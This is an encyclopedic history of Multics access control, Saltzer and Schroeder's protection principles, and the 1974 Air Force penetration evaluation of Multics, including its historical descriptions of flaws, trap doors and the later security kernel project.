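# Project MAC's computer security work and Saltzer and Schroeder's protection principles

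## How Multics controlled access to shared information

Multics was a time-sharing operating system, which let many people use one large computer at the same time. Each user could control who else could read, change or run the files they stored there. Project MAC, a research programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began Multics in 1965 with Bell Telephone Laboratories and General Electric, which supplied the computer. The last installation shut down in 2000. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, two of the MIT researchers who worked on protection in Multics, later turned what they had learned into a list of design principles for secure systems.

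### Project MAC and the computer utility

Most large computers of the 1950s ran one job after another. Programmers handed in punched cards and came back later for a printout. Under time-sharing, the computer switched rapidly among people typing at terminals, so each could work with it directly. A group at MIT led by Fernando Corbató demonstrated an early version, the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS), in November 1961.

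Project MAC opened on 1 July 1963 with funding from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) of the US Department of Defense. Van Vleck, in *Project MAC*, traces it to a suggestion by J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the agency's computing office. MIT's *Fact Sheet on Project MAC* (1964) puts the opening contract at $2,220,000 and expands MAC as both "machine-aided cognition", the project's aim, and "multiple access computers", its tool. Within the project, Corbató's computer systems group developed Multics, while Marvin Minsky's group worked on artificial intelligence. Van Vleck writes in *B2 Security Evaluation* that ARPA's funding did not push Multics towards features for the armed forces. One of the 1965 papers announcing the system disclaimed any defence against "sustained and intelligently conceived espionage".

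The designers of Multics had a computing utility in mind. John McCarthy, then at MIT, had proposed in 1961 that computing might one day reach customers the way telephone service did. *Multics* (Corbató, Saltzer and Clingen, 1972) dates serious planning for a prototype of such a utility to 1964. *Introduction and Overview of the Multics System* (Corbató and Vyssotsky, 1965) describes a system that would run day and night, like the telephone or power systems.

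Schroeder and Saltzer (1972) wrote in *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* that the users of a computer utility have different goals and answer to different authorities, and will share a machine only if each can be independent of the rest. Isolating users completely would have met that need, but it would have kept them from building on each other's programs and data, which was the main attraction of a shared machine. In a remark recorded by Van Vleck, Saltzer recalled that CTSS users had turned out to have "a huge appetite to share", and that Multics was therefore built to allow as much sharing as possible, under control.

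*A General-Purpose File System For Secondary Storage* (Daley and Neumann, 1965) lists threats to guard against, including people masquerading as someone else, accidents and malice by users with or without permission, accidents that users inflict on themselves, and tampering with the safeguards.

### Who may use a segment

Multics kept stored information in segments. A segment was roughly a file, held up to 262,144 36-bit words, and was the smallest unit that could be protected separately. Each segment had an access control list naming who could use it and in what ways. Saltzer described the scheme as it stood in the summer of 1973, first in a conference paper, *Protection and Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, and then in a revised journal version, *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (1974).

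A user's programs ran inside a process, which was the user's only means of reaching stored information. When Multics created the process, it attached a name that no program could forge. The name identified the principal, the person responsible for whatever the process did. Multics relied on a password to establish that identity, even for unattended jobs. One unattended job could start another, but someone logged in at a terminal had to start the first.

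The principal identifier combined a user's name, a project and a compartment. A user called Jones, working on the Inventory project and choosing compartment "a", was identified as `Jones.Inventory.a`. Jones might belong to several projects but had to pick one at login. Compartments were meant to protect users' files from borrowed programs they had not inspected. A user could reserve certain files for compartment "a" and run the program in compartment "b", where it could not reach them. In 1974 the compartment feature was still unfinished and was used only to distinguish interactive sessions from unattended ones.

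Entries on an access control list had the same three parts, with an asterisk meaning "any". `Jones.*.*` covered Jones on every project and in every compartment, while `*.Inventory.*` covered everyone working on Inventory. Multics compared the names part by part, so `Jones.*.*` did not match a project called Jones. The permitted uses followed the name: r for reading, w for writing and e for executing the segment as a program.

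Several entries could fit the same person, and the rule was that the first match decided. Saltzer's example is a list of two entries:

1. `Smith.Inventory.*` (none)
2. `*.Inventory.*` rw

Suppose that Jones and Smith both work on Inventory, and that Smith also belongs to a project called Payroll.

| Principal identifier | Entry that decides | Access | Access if the two entries changed places |
|---|---|---|---|
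| `Jones.Inventory.a` | the second | read and write | read and write |
| `Smith.Inventory.a` | the first | none | read and write |
| `Smith.Payroll.a` | no entry matches | none | none |

The first entry bars Smith whenever he works on Inventory, whichever compartment he chooses, because the asterisk matches them all. He is also barred when he works on Payroll, because neither entry matches him there and Multics refused access to anyone without a matching entry. If the owner later added `Smith.*.*` rw, Smith could use the segment while working on Payroll but still not while working on Inventory.

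If the entries were reversed, the search would stop at `*.Inventory.*` and Smith would be able to read and write, despite the denial later in the list. Multics sorted each new entry into place automatically. It put entries with a specific first part before those with an asterisk there, then ordered each group the same way by the second part, and then by the third.

Sorting usually produced the intended result, but not always. For example, a list might contain `Jones.*.*` r and `*.Inventory.*` rw. The owner may have meant to let Jones always read the segment and to let Inventory members, including Jones, change it too. But the entry with Jones's name sorts first, so Jones can never write. In the 1974 version, Saltzer conceded that the aim of handling ordinary intentions automatically had been "achieved only partially".

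The Smith entry existed only to exclude, which conflicted with one of Saltzer's own design principles, that protection should rest on permission rather than exclusion. He argued that a faulty mechanism for granting access tends to refuse somebody, who complains, while a faulty mechanism for denying access tends to let somebody in, perhaps without anyone noticing. In a footnote, Saltzer admitted that the feature "violates design principle three" and said that he had kept it because listing every user except the excluded few seemed clumsy.

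It is a reasonable defence, especially since a project's membership could change without a segment's owner knowing. But an owner who typed "Smyth" instead of "Smith" when denying access would have left Smith with full access, and Multics would have given no warning. An early version checked that each name on a list belonged to a registered user, but the designers removed the check because anyone could have used it to find out who was registered.

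### From the list to the hardware

A running program refers to memory at nearly every step, too often for software to search a list of names each time. Multics therefore searched the list once and stored the result where the processor would check it on every reference.

Before a process could use a segment, it had to call the supervisor, the central part of the operating system, to add the segment to the memory the process could address. The supervisor found the segment in its directory and compared the principal identifier with the access control list. It then wrote a descriptor, a protected record containing the segment's physical location, its size, and separate bits for read, write and execute permission, which came from the matching entry in the list.

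From then on, a program referred to any word in the segment by a pair of numbers, one for the segment and one for the word. The processor had to look up the descriptor anyway to find the physical address, so checking the permission bits added little work. In the example, Jones's descriptor would have the read and write bits on and the execute bit off. If Jones tried to run the segment as a program, the processor would stop the attempt and pass control to the supervisor.

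Each process had its own descriptors, so a colleague with read-only permission could use the same physical copy of the data as Jones, at the same moment on a second processor, with different permission bits. Multics kept the permissions with the descriptor rather than the data to allow this.

If an owner removed Jones from a segment's access list while his process was running, a descriptor based on the earlier decision would still have given him access. To prevent this, Multics kept pointers from each segment back to the descriptors made from its list. Saltzer reports that a change to the list therefore took effect in all of them immediately.

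The supervisor also ran under descriptors, except for about the first hundred instructions after the system was loaded. Supervisor programs were not writeable and supervisor data was not executable. This exposed many addressing errors as protection violations during development instead of leaving them in the finished system. Only one procedure wrote descriptors, and it too accessed them through a descriptor.

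### Rings and protected subsystems

Read, write and execute bits apply equally to every program in a process. This is too coarse for a case Schroeder and Saltzer describe, in which user A wants to let user B consult sensitive data only through a program of A's that records each use. B's process should have access to the data only while A's program is running. The supervisor needs the same arrangement because it runs inside every user's process and works on tables that the user must not access.

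The general form of this arrangement is a protected subsystem, a collection of programs and data that outsiders can use only by calling designated entry points. Multics built such subsystems out of rings, eight levels of privilege numbered from 0 to 7. A program in a given ring could do whatever programs in the higher-numbered rings of the same process could do, and usually more. Schroeder and Saltzer set out the intended uses:

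| Ring | Use |
|---|---|
| 0 | Innermost supervisor: access control, basic input and output, sharing of memory and processors |
| 1 | Rest of the supervisor, including accounting |
| 2 and 3 | Protected subsystems written by users |
| 4 | Ordinary user programs |
| 5 | Programs under test, or borrowed and not trusted |
| 6 and 7 | Programs with no direct access to the supervisor, such as student exercises under a grading program in ring 4 |

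Each descriptor also held ring numbers, which limited the rings from which a program could read, write, execute or call the segment. Suppose that A puts the sensitive data and the recording program in ring 3. B's own program, in ring 4, tries to read the data directly, and the processor blocks the attempt. When B's program calls A's program instead, the processor moves the process into ring 3. A's program records the request and reads the data, and the process returns to ring 4 when the call ends. The call must enter A's program at one of the entry points A has designated, known as gates. Otherwise B could jump into the middle of A's program, past the instructions that record the request.

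B could also call A's program properly but pass it the address of something B had no right to read, hoping that the more privileged program would fetch it. To prevent this, the processor checked addresses passed in this way as if the reference came from the caller's ring. The subsystem had to check whether the values at those addresses made sense.

The hardware protected the supervisor in the same way as any other protected subsystem. A user who wrote a proprietary compiler, or a database program that gave out statistics but hid the raw figures, could give it the same kind of protection without special privileges or an inspection for inclusion in the supervisor. On the GE 645, the first Multics machine, this was still partly theoretical. Software had to simulate the rings, crossing between them was slow, and the designers began with only three. The Honeywell 6180, in use at MIT by 1973, handled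 the usual crossings in hardware, so a call to a protected subsystem took no longer than any other call.

The weakness of rings is their strict order. A compiler in ring 3 is protected from a customer who calls it from ring 4, but it can access the customer's files in that process. If the customer runs the compiler in ring 5 instead, the customer's files are protected but the compiler is exposed to the customer. If both run in the same ring, neither is protected. Schroeder and Saltzer acknowledged that their scheme could not support "mutually suspicious programs" within a single process. They accepted this limit because a fixed order was easy to reason about and cheap to build, while designing a general scheme that was also simple and economical remained a hard research problem. Schroeder proposed a general scheme in his 1972 doctoral thesis, but Multics had not adopted it when Saltzer wrote.

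The restriction led the designers to shelve an early plan to let an owner attach a small program to an entry on an access control list. The program would have run before Multics granted access, and could have limited use to certain hours, for example, or asked another user for approval. It could not safely run among the programs of the person requesting access, who might subvert it, and it did not belong in the supervisor. The remaining option was to run it in a protected subsystem, but under the ring scheme that subsystem would have been able to reach all the files of anyone who opened the owner's segment.

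### Taking permission back

CTSS, by contrast, had given each file one set of restrictions that applied to every user. To borrow a file, a user placed a link to it in his own directory, and the link could add further restrictions. Saltzer observed in 1974 that these links were essentially a form of capability, an unforgeable ticket whose holder may use the object it names.

Access granted by ticket was easy to give but hard to revoke. The link that granted access was in the borrower's directory, so the owner had to alter that directory to take the access away. Finding out who could use a file meant searching every directory on the system, which took a lot of work and invaded other users' privacy. A person with two links to the same file could also have different rights depending on which link he used. Saltzer judged that this flexibility led to mistakes more often than it helped.

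Multics kept the permissions for each object in a single list stored with that object. The owner could read the list to see who was named on it and edit it to revoke access. Links remained as a convenient way to name objects but gave no access rights.

Even so, people who were not on a segment's access control list could still gain access to it. Multics arranged its directories in a tree, and anyone with permission to modify a directory could rewrite the access control lists of everything catalogued in it, including any directories below. Someone with authority near the top could therefore work down to a segment without being on its list. No single list in the system named everyone who could reach a given segment, though its owner would surely want to know. A graduate student wrote a program that printed all their names.

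Saltzer ranked the complexity of the user interface as the second serious weakness of Multics, after the amount of privileged code. A user creating a segment was supposed to decide which users and projects could access it and in which modes, whether to allow backup copies and printing, and whether it belonged in a protected subsystem. The user was then supposed to check how these choices interacted with the permissions on the directories above. To make this easier, the designers gave each directory a standard access list that Multics copied onto every new segment, so most people never had to write one. In an earlier version, all the segments in a directory shared a single common list. This seemed more flexible, but one change to the list could affect each segment differently, and the designers abandoned it after frequent mistakes.

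Defaults of this kind, Saltzer wrote, "merely hide the complex underlying structure". A user with an unusual requirement still had to work out the right combination from possibilities he only partly understood. Saltzer thought the remedy was to learn how people describe what they want protected and to build the controls around that. A user would soon hear from a colleague he had wrongly shut out, but he might learn that he had granted too much access only after the wrong person had read the file.

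## The eight principles of the 1975 paper

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. The paper was an invited tutorial in the *Proceedings of the IEEE* and drew on many systems besides Multics. An October 1974 draft with the same title was also meant for an MIT course. In the draft, Saltzer and Schroeder asked readers to check the historical credits. Many ideas about protection had spread by word of mouth or internal memo, so they credited whoever first saw that an idea applied to computers, even if someone else had invented it.

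### A negative requirement

The tutorial dealt mainly with protection in the narrow sense of controlling which running programs can access which stored information. Security, the broader term, also covered a locked computer room, enciphered telephone lines and shielding against electromagnetic eavesdropping.

Following specialists such as James Anderson, Saltzer and Schroeder divided security violations into three kinds:

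- Unauthorised release, in which someone reads information he has no right to. This could include inferring the content from patterns of use, or running a proprietary program without permission.
- Unauthorised modification, in which someone changes stored information, perhaps without ever seeing it.
- Unauthorised denial of use, in which someone prevents a legitimate user from reading or changing information. Crashing the system would do this, and so would "firing a bullet into a computer".

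Saltzer and Schroeder considered the biggest complication in a general-purpose system with remote terminals to be that an intruder could be an otherwise legitimate user of the same machine.

A secure system must prevent all unauthorised use of information, which Saltzer and Schroeder called "a negative kind of requirement". In one of their examples, an airline lets boarding agents, but not reservation agents, print passenger lists. The airline can show that the boarding agent's command works by printing a list, but to show that a reservation agent can never obtain one, it would have to anticipate every way the agent might try. They wrote that testing sample cases provides almost no information about whether all those ways are blocked. They also warned that concentrating on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat can produce false confidence in the system as a whole.

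Penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems had all shown that users could write programs to gain unauthorized access to information. Researchers were looking for construction methods that would systematically exclude flaws, but no complete method existed for large systems. In place of such a method, Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight principles drawn from experience, saying only that the principles tend to make flaws fewer and less serious.

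### How the list changed

Saltzer listed nine principles in a March 1973 draft of his paper on Multics and admitted that the designers had put some of them into words only as they worked. The list changed three times in the next two years.

| Principle | March 1973 | August 1973 | July 1974 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every designer should know the protection objectives | 1 | 1 | introductory remark | dropped |
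| Keep the design simple and small | 2 | 2 | dropped | economy of mechanism |
| Permission rather than exclusion | 3 | 3 | 1 | fail-safe defaults |
| Check every access | 4 | 4 | 2 | complete mediation |
| The design is not secret | 5 | 5 | 3 | open design |
| Least privilege | 6 | 6 | 4 | least privilege |
| Make correct use easy | 7 | 7 | 5 | psychological acceptability |
| Allow decentralised administration | 8 | functional objective | functional objective | not listed |
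| Allow for unforeseen protection schemes | 9 | functional objective | functional objective | not listed |
| Require two keys | | | | separation of privilege |
| Minimise shared mechanism | | | | least common mechanism |

The two items that became functional objectives in August 1973 describe what a system should offer its users, rather than how to build it without flaws. Saltzer wanted decentralised administration because a single administrator becomes a bottleneck, and users then get into the habit of bypassing him. The other objective, providing for unforeseen schemes, reappeared in the tutorial as a level of function called "user-programmed sharing controls", which Multics offered through protected subsystems.

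The original first principle came from experience with large projects, in which decisions that seemed not to matter often turned out to affect protection, and which could not survive many reversals of early decisions. By 1974 the principle had become a remark about communicating the design principles to every project member. The journal article omitted simplicity altogether, though in 1973 Saltzer had thought it worth repeating even if it was "stated so often that it becomes tiresome to hear". The tutorial restored simplicity as its first principle.

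### Simplicity and safe defaults

Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. This is common advice, but there is a special reason for it in protection. Ordinary use will not reveal an error that opens an unwanted path to a file, because users do not normally try to reach things they should not. Someone has to find the error by reading the software line by line and examining the hardware, which is practical only if the design is small. One of Saltzer and Schroeder's examples is a supervisor that protects itself from users with the same hardware that separates the users from each other.

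Saltzer and Schroeder credited the principle of fail-safe defaults to a 1965 suggestion by Edward Glaser. Under this principle, nobody has access to an object until a rule grants it. In a large system some objects will receive too little thought, so it is safer if they are closed by default.

The principle also makes mistakes easier to notice. Suppose a list contains ten names and a programming error makes the search stop after the ninth. If the list names the people allowed to read a file, the system refuses the tenth person, who reports the fault. If it names the people forbidden to read the file, the same error lets the tenth person read it. He might not try to read it for months, and when he does, he has no reason to report the error.

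This is only a tendency, and Saltzer and Schroeder described it as one. A permission rule that names too many people is just as hard to notice as a faulty exclusion.

### Checking every access

Complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder called it "the primary underpinning of the protection system". It applies during startup, recovery from failure, shutdown and maintenance, a point the 1974 article had omitted and the tutorial restored. It also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, since a check against the wrong person's permissions is useless.

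Saltzer gave examples from the routine running of Multics. Operators' processes made the backup copies and printed users' files, and access control lists restricted these processes like any others. An owner who left the printer process off a segment's list could be sure that nobody would print the segment by accident, although anyone allowed to read it could still print a copy. Another operator's process read punched cards into a system directory and left the user a note to collect the contents, so nobody could overwrite a colleague's segment by handing in a false deck.

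Checking permissions takes time, so designers are tempted to check once and remember the result. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted such proposals "examined skeptically". A remembered result goes out of date when the owner changes the permissions, so the designer must ensure that every change in authority updates every remembered copy. A Multics descriptor would have gone out of date in this way without the pointers that led back to it. But withdrawing access immediately may severely disrupt the person using the file.

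This was also one of Saltzer's objections to the shelved plan to attach programs to access control list entries. Running the owner's program at every reference would have taken a lot of computing time, but running it only when a process first added the segment to its memory would have left later references unchecked.

### Open design

Open design means that a mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on attackers' ignorance of how it works. Many reviewers can then examine the design without weakening the protection, and a sceptical customer can check that it is adequate. Saltzer and Schroeder added that keeping a widely distributed system secret is unrealistic. They cited a 1964 report by Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Saltzer recalled that in the Multics project, violations of this principle "sent a surprising number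 of design proposals back to the drawing boards".

Password storage is a good example. Roger Needham of Cambridge University had suggested passing each password through a transformation that is hard to reverse and storing only the result. When a user types a password, the system transforms it and compares the result with the stored one. An attacker who knows the transformation and steals the stored results still has to find a password that produces one of them.

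Saltzer and Schroeder recorded an objection from people used to military security, who generally agreed that a mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance of its design. Some of them would still have kept the design secret, because secrecy can make an attack harder and, in particular, more likely to be detected. Saltzer and Schroeder did not answer this directly. A secret design can still be required to hold up if it leaks, but it loses the benefit of outside review. Military classification had also limited open research in cryptography, where they counted only three papers with significant contributions between the Second World War and 1975.

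### Dividing and limiting authority

Separation of privilege means requiring two keys instead of one where feasible. Needham had pointed out its relevance to computers in 1973. Once the mechanism is locked, different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Banks use this for safe-deposit boxes, and the military uses it for nuclear weapons, which fire only if two people give the correct command. In a computer, a committee's database might accept changes only under a principal that all the members must agree to use. In what Saltzer and Schroeder called a "buddy" system, a change to an access control list would take effect only after a second person attempted the same change.

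Least privilege means that every program and every user should operate with only the privileges needed for the job. The 1973 and 1974 versions had mentioned only "every privileged user", and the tutorial extended it to all users. The principle's main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the ways privileged programs can interact and leaves fewer programs to examine if someone misuses a privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder compared it to the military rule of "need-to-know" and said it gives designers a basis for deciding where to put "firewalls" between parts of a system.

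Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a person responsible for very valuable information who sometimes uses the computer for unrelated work. He can log in for that work as a different principal with no access to the information. He is just as trustworthy under either identity, but a mistake made under the second cannot damage the valuable files.

Least common mechanism means minimising the machinery that several users share and all of them depend on. Saltzer and Schroeder credit this principle to a 1974 paper by Gerald Popek. Anything shared, especially a shared variable, may carry information from one user to another. A borrowed program that cannot write to anyone else's files might still send a message by varying how often it moves data in and out of main memory, if other users can observe the changes. Researchers called this "banging on the walls".

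A shared mechanism must also satisfy every user who relies on it, which is presumably harder than satisfying one or two. Saltzer and Schroeder would therefore put a new function in a library rather than in the supervisor. A user who distrusts a library procedure can avoid being harmed by a mistake in it by replacing it or not using it, whereas a mistake in a supervisor procedure puts all users at risk.

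### Ease of use

Psychological acceptability means making protection easy enough that people apply it routinely and correctly. The controls should also match users' idea of what they want to protect. If users have to translate that idea into a very different language, they will make errors. Saltzer wrote in 1973 that earlier systems had many examples of users who ignored or bypassed protection because it was inconvenient.

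The Multics login procedure was designed with this in mind. Terminals of the time printed on paper, so a typed password could remain on the page for anyone to read. Multics either turned off the printer while the user typed the password or first printed jumbled characters where it would appear. The system could have told users to tear off the paper and destroy it, but Saltzer thought that protecting passwords routinely would encourage users to take security seriously. It also meant that a user whose boss was looking over his shoulder did not have to hide the password and risk implying that the boss could not be trusted.

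### Two doubtful principles

Saltzer and Schroeder took two further ideas from analysts of physical security and warned that they applied "only imperfectly to computer systems". The first, work factor, means comparing the cost of defeating a mechanism with the attacker's resources. Their example is a password of four letters:

26 × 26 × 26 × 26 = 456,976 possibilities

This may be adequate if an attacker has to type every guess at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million passwords a second will exhaust the possibilities in less than half a second.

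Saltzer had made a more detailed estimate for Multics in 1973. The system offered users randomly generated passwords of eight characters, made pronounceable by following the patterns of letter pairs in English. These patterns made the passwords easier to remember but also easier to guess. Each character carried a little less than four bits of information, so a password carried about 30 bits, and an attacker using the best strategy would need about a billion guesses. Saltzer supposed that he had 100 computer-driven terminals, each taking 10 milliseconds per guess:

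- 100 terminals × 100 guesses a second = 10,000 guesses a second
- 1,000,000,000 guesses ÷ 10,000 a second = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

Saltzer rounded this to "one full day". Completely random characters would have increased the work by several orders of magnitude, but he thought that people might then write their passwords down, which would undo the gain. The estimate also assumed that the attacker could not narrow the search, but people who chose their own passwords often made that possible. The tutorial cites a study of about 300 such passwords, in which more than half were short enough to find by trying every combination or were based on something like the owner's name, telephone number or birth date.

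The work needed to guess a password can be estimated by counting the possible passwords. Many other protection mechanisms are logically impossible to defeat by direct attack, so an intruder has to wait for a hardware fault or look for a programming error. Saltzer and Schroeder thought it very difficult to estimate how long either would take.

The other idea, compromise recording, is to ensure that the owner finds out if a break-in succeeds. A general who knows that the enemy has seen his plan can make a new one. A flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock is easy to break into, but the next person to use it will see the damage. Multics used a form of this idea. When a user logged in, it showed him the time and place of his previous login so that he might notice if someone else had used his password.

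Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that computers could rely on such records. A break-in usually causes no physical damage, and a clever attacker can undo the logical damage and alter the records of what he did. They also mentioned a proposal to plant fake flaws in a system and monitor who tried to exploit them, but did not pursue it because they considered it counterintelligence.

### Access control lists and capabilities

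Much of the rest of the tutorial compares two ways of deciding who may use an object. An access control list works like a shop clerk's list of credit customers. The clerk asks for the customer's name and looks for it on the list. A capability works like a door key, which works for whoever holds it. Capabilities are faster to check, because the system makes one comparison instead of searching a list, and one program can easily give another access to exactly the objects it needs. But the system does not track how the holder obtained a capability, so it can be hard to establish who is accountable for its use.

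Capabilities in general had the same weaknesses as the CTSS links. If Doe gives Smith a capability to read a segment and then changes his mind, he cannot disable Smith's copy. He could destroy the segment, but that would also cut off people he still trusts. Smith may also have passed on copies without telling Doe, so to find out who has access, Doe would have to trace every possible path to a copy.

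An access control list avoids these problems, but Saltzer and Schroeder said that reading it only "apparently" shows who has access, because other people may be able to change the list.

Designers had proposed several remedies for the weaknesses of capabilities. A system could mark a capability so that its recipient could not store a copy, or allow capabilities only in certain segments, which would leave fewer places to search for them. It could also limit how many times access could pass from one user to the next, as CTSS had done. David Redell proposed in 1974 that an owner give each person a capability for a separate intermediate object that led to the real one. The owner could cut off one person by destroying that person's intermediate object. This solved revocation but did little to stop people passing on access or to show who had it. Restrictions on copying also removed some of the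 flexibility that made capabilities attractive.

Most real systems combined the two methods, as a convention does. Staff at the entrance check each delegate's identity and issue a badge, and the guards at each session check only the badge. In the tutorial's version, the system saves the result of the list search as a capability in a hidden "shadow" register, which serves the same purpose as a Multics descriptor. Unlike in Multics, removing someone from the list does not affect registers already loaded. The system could restore full control by clearing all the shadow registers whenever a list changes and searching the lists again.

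Without that extra step, the design falls short of complete mediation, but Saltzer and Schroeder did not rule it out. They wrote that the eight principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as absolute rules. A violation is a symptom of potential trouble, and the designer should review that part of the system carefully to be sure that the trouble "has been accounted for or is unimportant".

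## Testing Multics by attack and by redesign

### Too much privileged code

Saltzer's August 1973 list of weaknesses in Multics began with the amount of code that could, in principle, break its protection. About 400 of the system's roughly 2,000 program modules ran in its most protected part, where they handled start-up, shutdown, storage and other supervisor functions. Descriptors guarded these modules against accidental addressing errors but could not confine them, because code with that much privilege could make whatever descriptors it needed. An error in any of these modules might therefore expose every file, and a system programmer could plant such an error on purpose. The code was too long and intricate for anyone to check line by line, so Multics fell short of economy of mechanism.

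Saltzer gave three reasons why Multics had so much privileged code. First, calls between rings were slow on the original Multics machine, so designers put functions in the most protected ring to avoid them. Second, programmers took shortcuts to get an early version running. Third, when nobody had worked out which parts of a complicated subsystem needed protection, the designers protected all of it. Saltzer thought that with ring hardware and hindsight, they could shrink the privileged code "perhaps by as much as an order of magnitude".

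He added that an attacker could not immediately exploit any of the weaknesses in his paper. But Multics did have actual holes. Saltzer (1973) had sent colleagues the fifth revision of his *List of Multics Security Holes*, which covered reported flaws that were still unfixed on the machine in service. By then, two Air Force officers had been breaking into Multics for several months.

### The Air Force evaluation

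In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), Paul Karger and Roger Schell reprinted their June 1974 evaluation of Multics and explained how it came about. The Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon wanted to serve people with different security clearances on one computer. The Air Force proposed improving Multics for this purpose, but Honeywell, which made the system, at first declined because it considered Multics secure enough. Karger and Schell, who had both worked on Multics as students at MIT, set out to show that it was not.

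Karger and Schell attacked the 645, the original Multics machine, aiming to find one flaw each in hardware, software and operating procedures. They rehearsed at the Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force laboratory, then repeated the attacks at MIT, where a crash might have revealed what they were doing. At MIT they bought computer time like other customers and used no privileged accounts. The work took less than half of one person's time.

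They tested the hardware with a program that ran in the background and, once a minute, tried something the processor should refuse. In 1,100 hours it found no failed component, but it uncovered a design error. When instructions were arranged in a certain way, the processor read or wrote a segment without checking the permissions in its descriptor. The error violated complete mediation in the processor, on which all the other checks depended. Honeywell indicated informally that engineers had introduced it while modifying the MIT machine and had then made the same change at every other site.

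The search for software flaws turned up three:

- **Addresses from users.** On the 645, software had to check any address that a user's program passed to the supervisor. The checking routine followed the address once, and the supervisor followed it again to do the work. A user could supply an indirect address that changed in between, so the routine approved one location and the supervisor wrote to another. This also broke complete mediation, because nothing had checked the access that actually took place.
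- **A privileged program among users' programs.** The 645 had a "master mode" in which it skipped access checks, and the original design confined this mode to ring 0. To handle program errors faster, the designers moved one master-mode program into the ring where users' programs ran. It trusted a value that its caller could set, so a malicious caller could send the processor elsewhere with the checks still off. The program needed master mode for a single instruction, and giving it so much more power broke least privilege.
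- **An unfinished audit.** The designers had once locked a register that the supervisor relied on, then unlocked it because the lock hampered people who were writing programming languages. Code throughout ring 0 still assumed that users could not change the register. The designers began looking for such code but never finished, and Karger and Schell guessed correctly that some remained. The supervisor was too large to audit reliably, another failure of economy of mechanism.

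Once past these controls, an attacker could also defeat the procedures meant to catch him. Karger and Schell altered the supervisor's record of who they were and could then act as any user, while the list of people logged in still showed their real names. They also obtained the password file. Multics stored passwords only in transformed form, but the transformation could be reversed. Van Vleck, who wrote that code, recalls on Multicians, a website about the system, that it squared each password and discarded some of the result. The attackers undid it with only a few hundred guesses, and at a meeting they handed him his own password on a slip of paper.

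Staff checked the dates on system programs for signs of tampering, so Karger and Schell changed the programs and then restored the old dates. The routine that reset the dates was meant only for maintenance staff, but ordinary users could call it, another breach of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder had seen this weakness in compromise recording, since an attacker can undo the record of tampering. Karger and Schell called such controls "security blankets" when the hardware and software beneath them do not work. When one failed attack crashed the system, the staff blamed a disk error.

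Their last demonstration was a trap door, hidden code that gave access to anyone who supplied a secret key. They planted one in the program library at MIT, and it passed from there into the running system. Honeywell removed it in the spring of 1973, before it reached other sites. They later planted a harmless version in the software for the new Honeywell 6180, which Honeywell shipped to customers, including the Pentagon. It was discovered about a year after the evaluation appeared, when an intensive audit at General Motors found an odd error.

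Karger and Schell estimated that the break-ins took 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time, excluding the hardware testing program and the work of reversing the password transformation. They thought a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience of Multics could have done the same. Access to the source code, which any user at MIT could read, helped Karger and Schell, but they did not recommend secrecy. They argued that hiding known flaws does not deter a sophisticated attacker and can delay a proper solution.

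### What the new hardware fixed

The 6180 fixed all the flaws in the 645 that the evaluation described. Its hardware checked addresses passed between rings, and its version of master mode worked only in ring 0 and left access checks on.

Schroeder and Saltzer described the ring hardware in 1971, according to a bibliography on Multicians, and Karger and Schell identified their first software flaws in June 1972. These dates do not support Van Vleck's claim that the attack led Schroeder and Saltzer to propose the hardware.

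The 6180 had its own flaws, and a brief look was enough to find some. The designers had not set the limit that forces callers to enter one privileged segment through its gates. They had also merged the separate sets of descriptors that each process had needed for different rings. This left two descriptors for a program reserved for administrators, only one of which enforced the program's access control list. Karger and Schell found and exploited this flaw in less than five hours. In September 1973 they used it to print an unauthorised message on the operator's console at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix, and Honeywell did not identify the cause until the following March.

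Saltzer, Janson and Hunt (1974), in *Some Multics Security Holes Which Were Closed by 6180 Hardware*, were reassured that all the flaws found so far were errors of detail and none had required a change to the overall design. Karger and Schell also thought the design sound and considered Multics much better than other systems, but they were not reassured, because repairing the known flaws did not show how many others remained. They concluded that Multics could serve a "benign" group of users who were all cleared at least to Secret, but not people who might attack it.

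For wider use, they wanted the Air Force to rebuild Multics around a security kernel. Every access would pass through the kernel, no user could tamper with it, and it would be small enough to prove correct.

They held to this view in 2002, although they judged Multics more secure than most commercial systems then on sale. They found essentially no buffer overflows in its published history. In a buffer overflow, a program copies in more data than it has room for, overwriting neighbouring memory and often letting an attacker run their own instructions. They credited the programming language PL/I, which cut off text that was too long, and hardware that prevented data from being executed. They also compared the size of Ring 0, about 628 kilobytes in 1973, with that of a security module for Linux, which took an estimated 1,767 kilobytes with its example rules, not counting Linux itself. They warned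 that these figures were "quite inexact".

### A kernel that auditors could read

*Final Report of the Multics Kernel Design Project* (Schroeder, Clark and colleagues, 1977) describes the attempt to build such a kernel. Honeywell, the Air Force and ARPA sponsored the work at MIT, which began in 1974. The team wanted a full-scale Multics whose privileged code an auditor could read and understand. Smaller experimental systems could not show whether this was possible because they left out awkward features such as storage quotas and backups.

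An auditor also needs to know what the code is supposed to enforce. The access control lists, rings and passwords of Multics did not fit any simple model, so the project adopted one that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula had developed at MITRE, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force. In the MITRE model, information has a secrecy level, such as Secret, and belongs to compartments for particular subjects. A program may read only what its user is cleared to see. It may not write what it reads where people without that clearance could see it, so even a malicious borrowed program cannot leak secrets to them. These rules are mandatory because users cannot waive them, whereas access control lists are discretionary because owners decide whom to admit.

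Honeywell added mandatory controls to Multics, and the Pentagon centre began using them. MITRE, and later the research institute SRI, worked on a formal specification. MIT's task was to simplify the supervisor.

In *Security Kernel Evaluation for Multics* (1975), Schroeder used the principle of least common mechanism to decide what belonged in the kernel. The kernel would hold only the mechanisms that users must share to exchange information, communicate and divide the computer's resources. Everything else could run as a private copy in each user's process.

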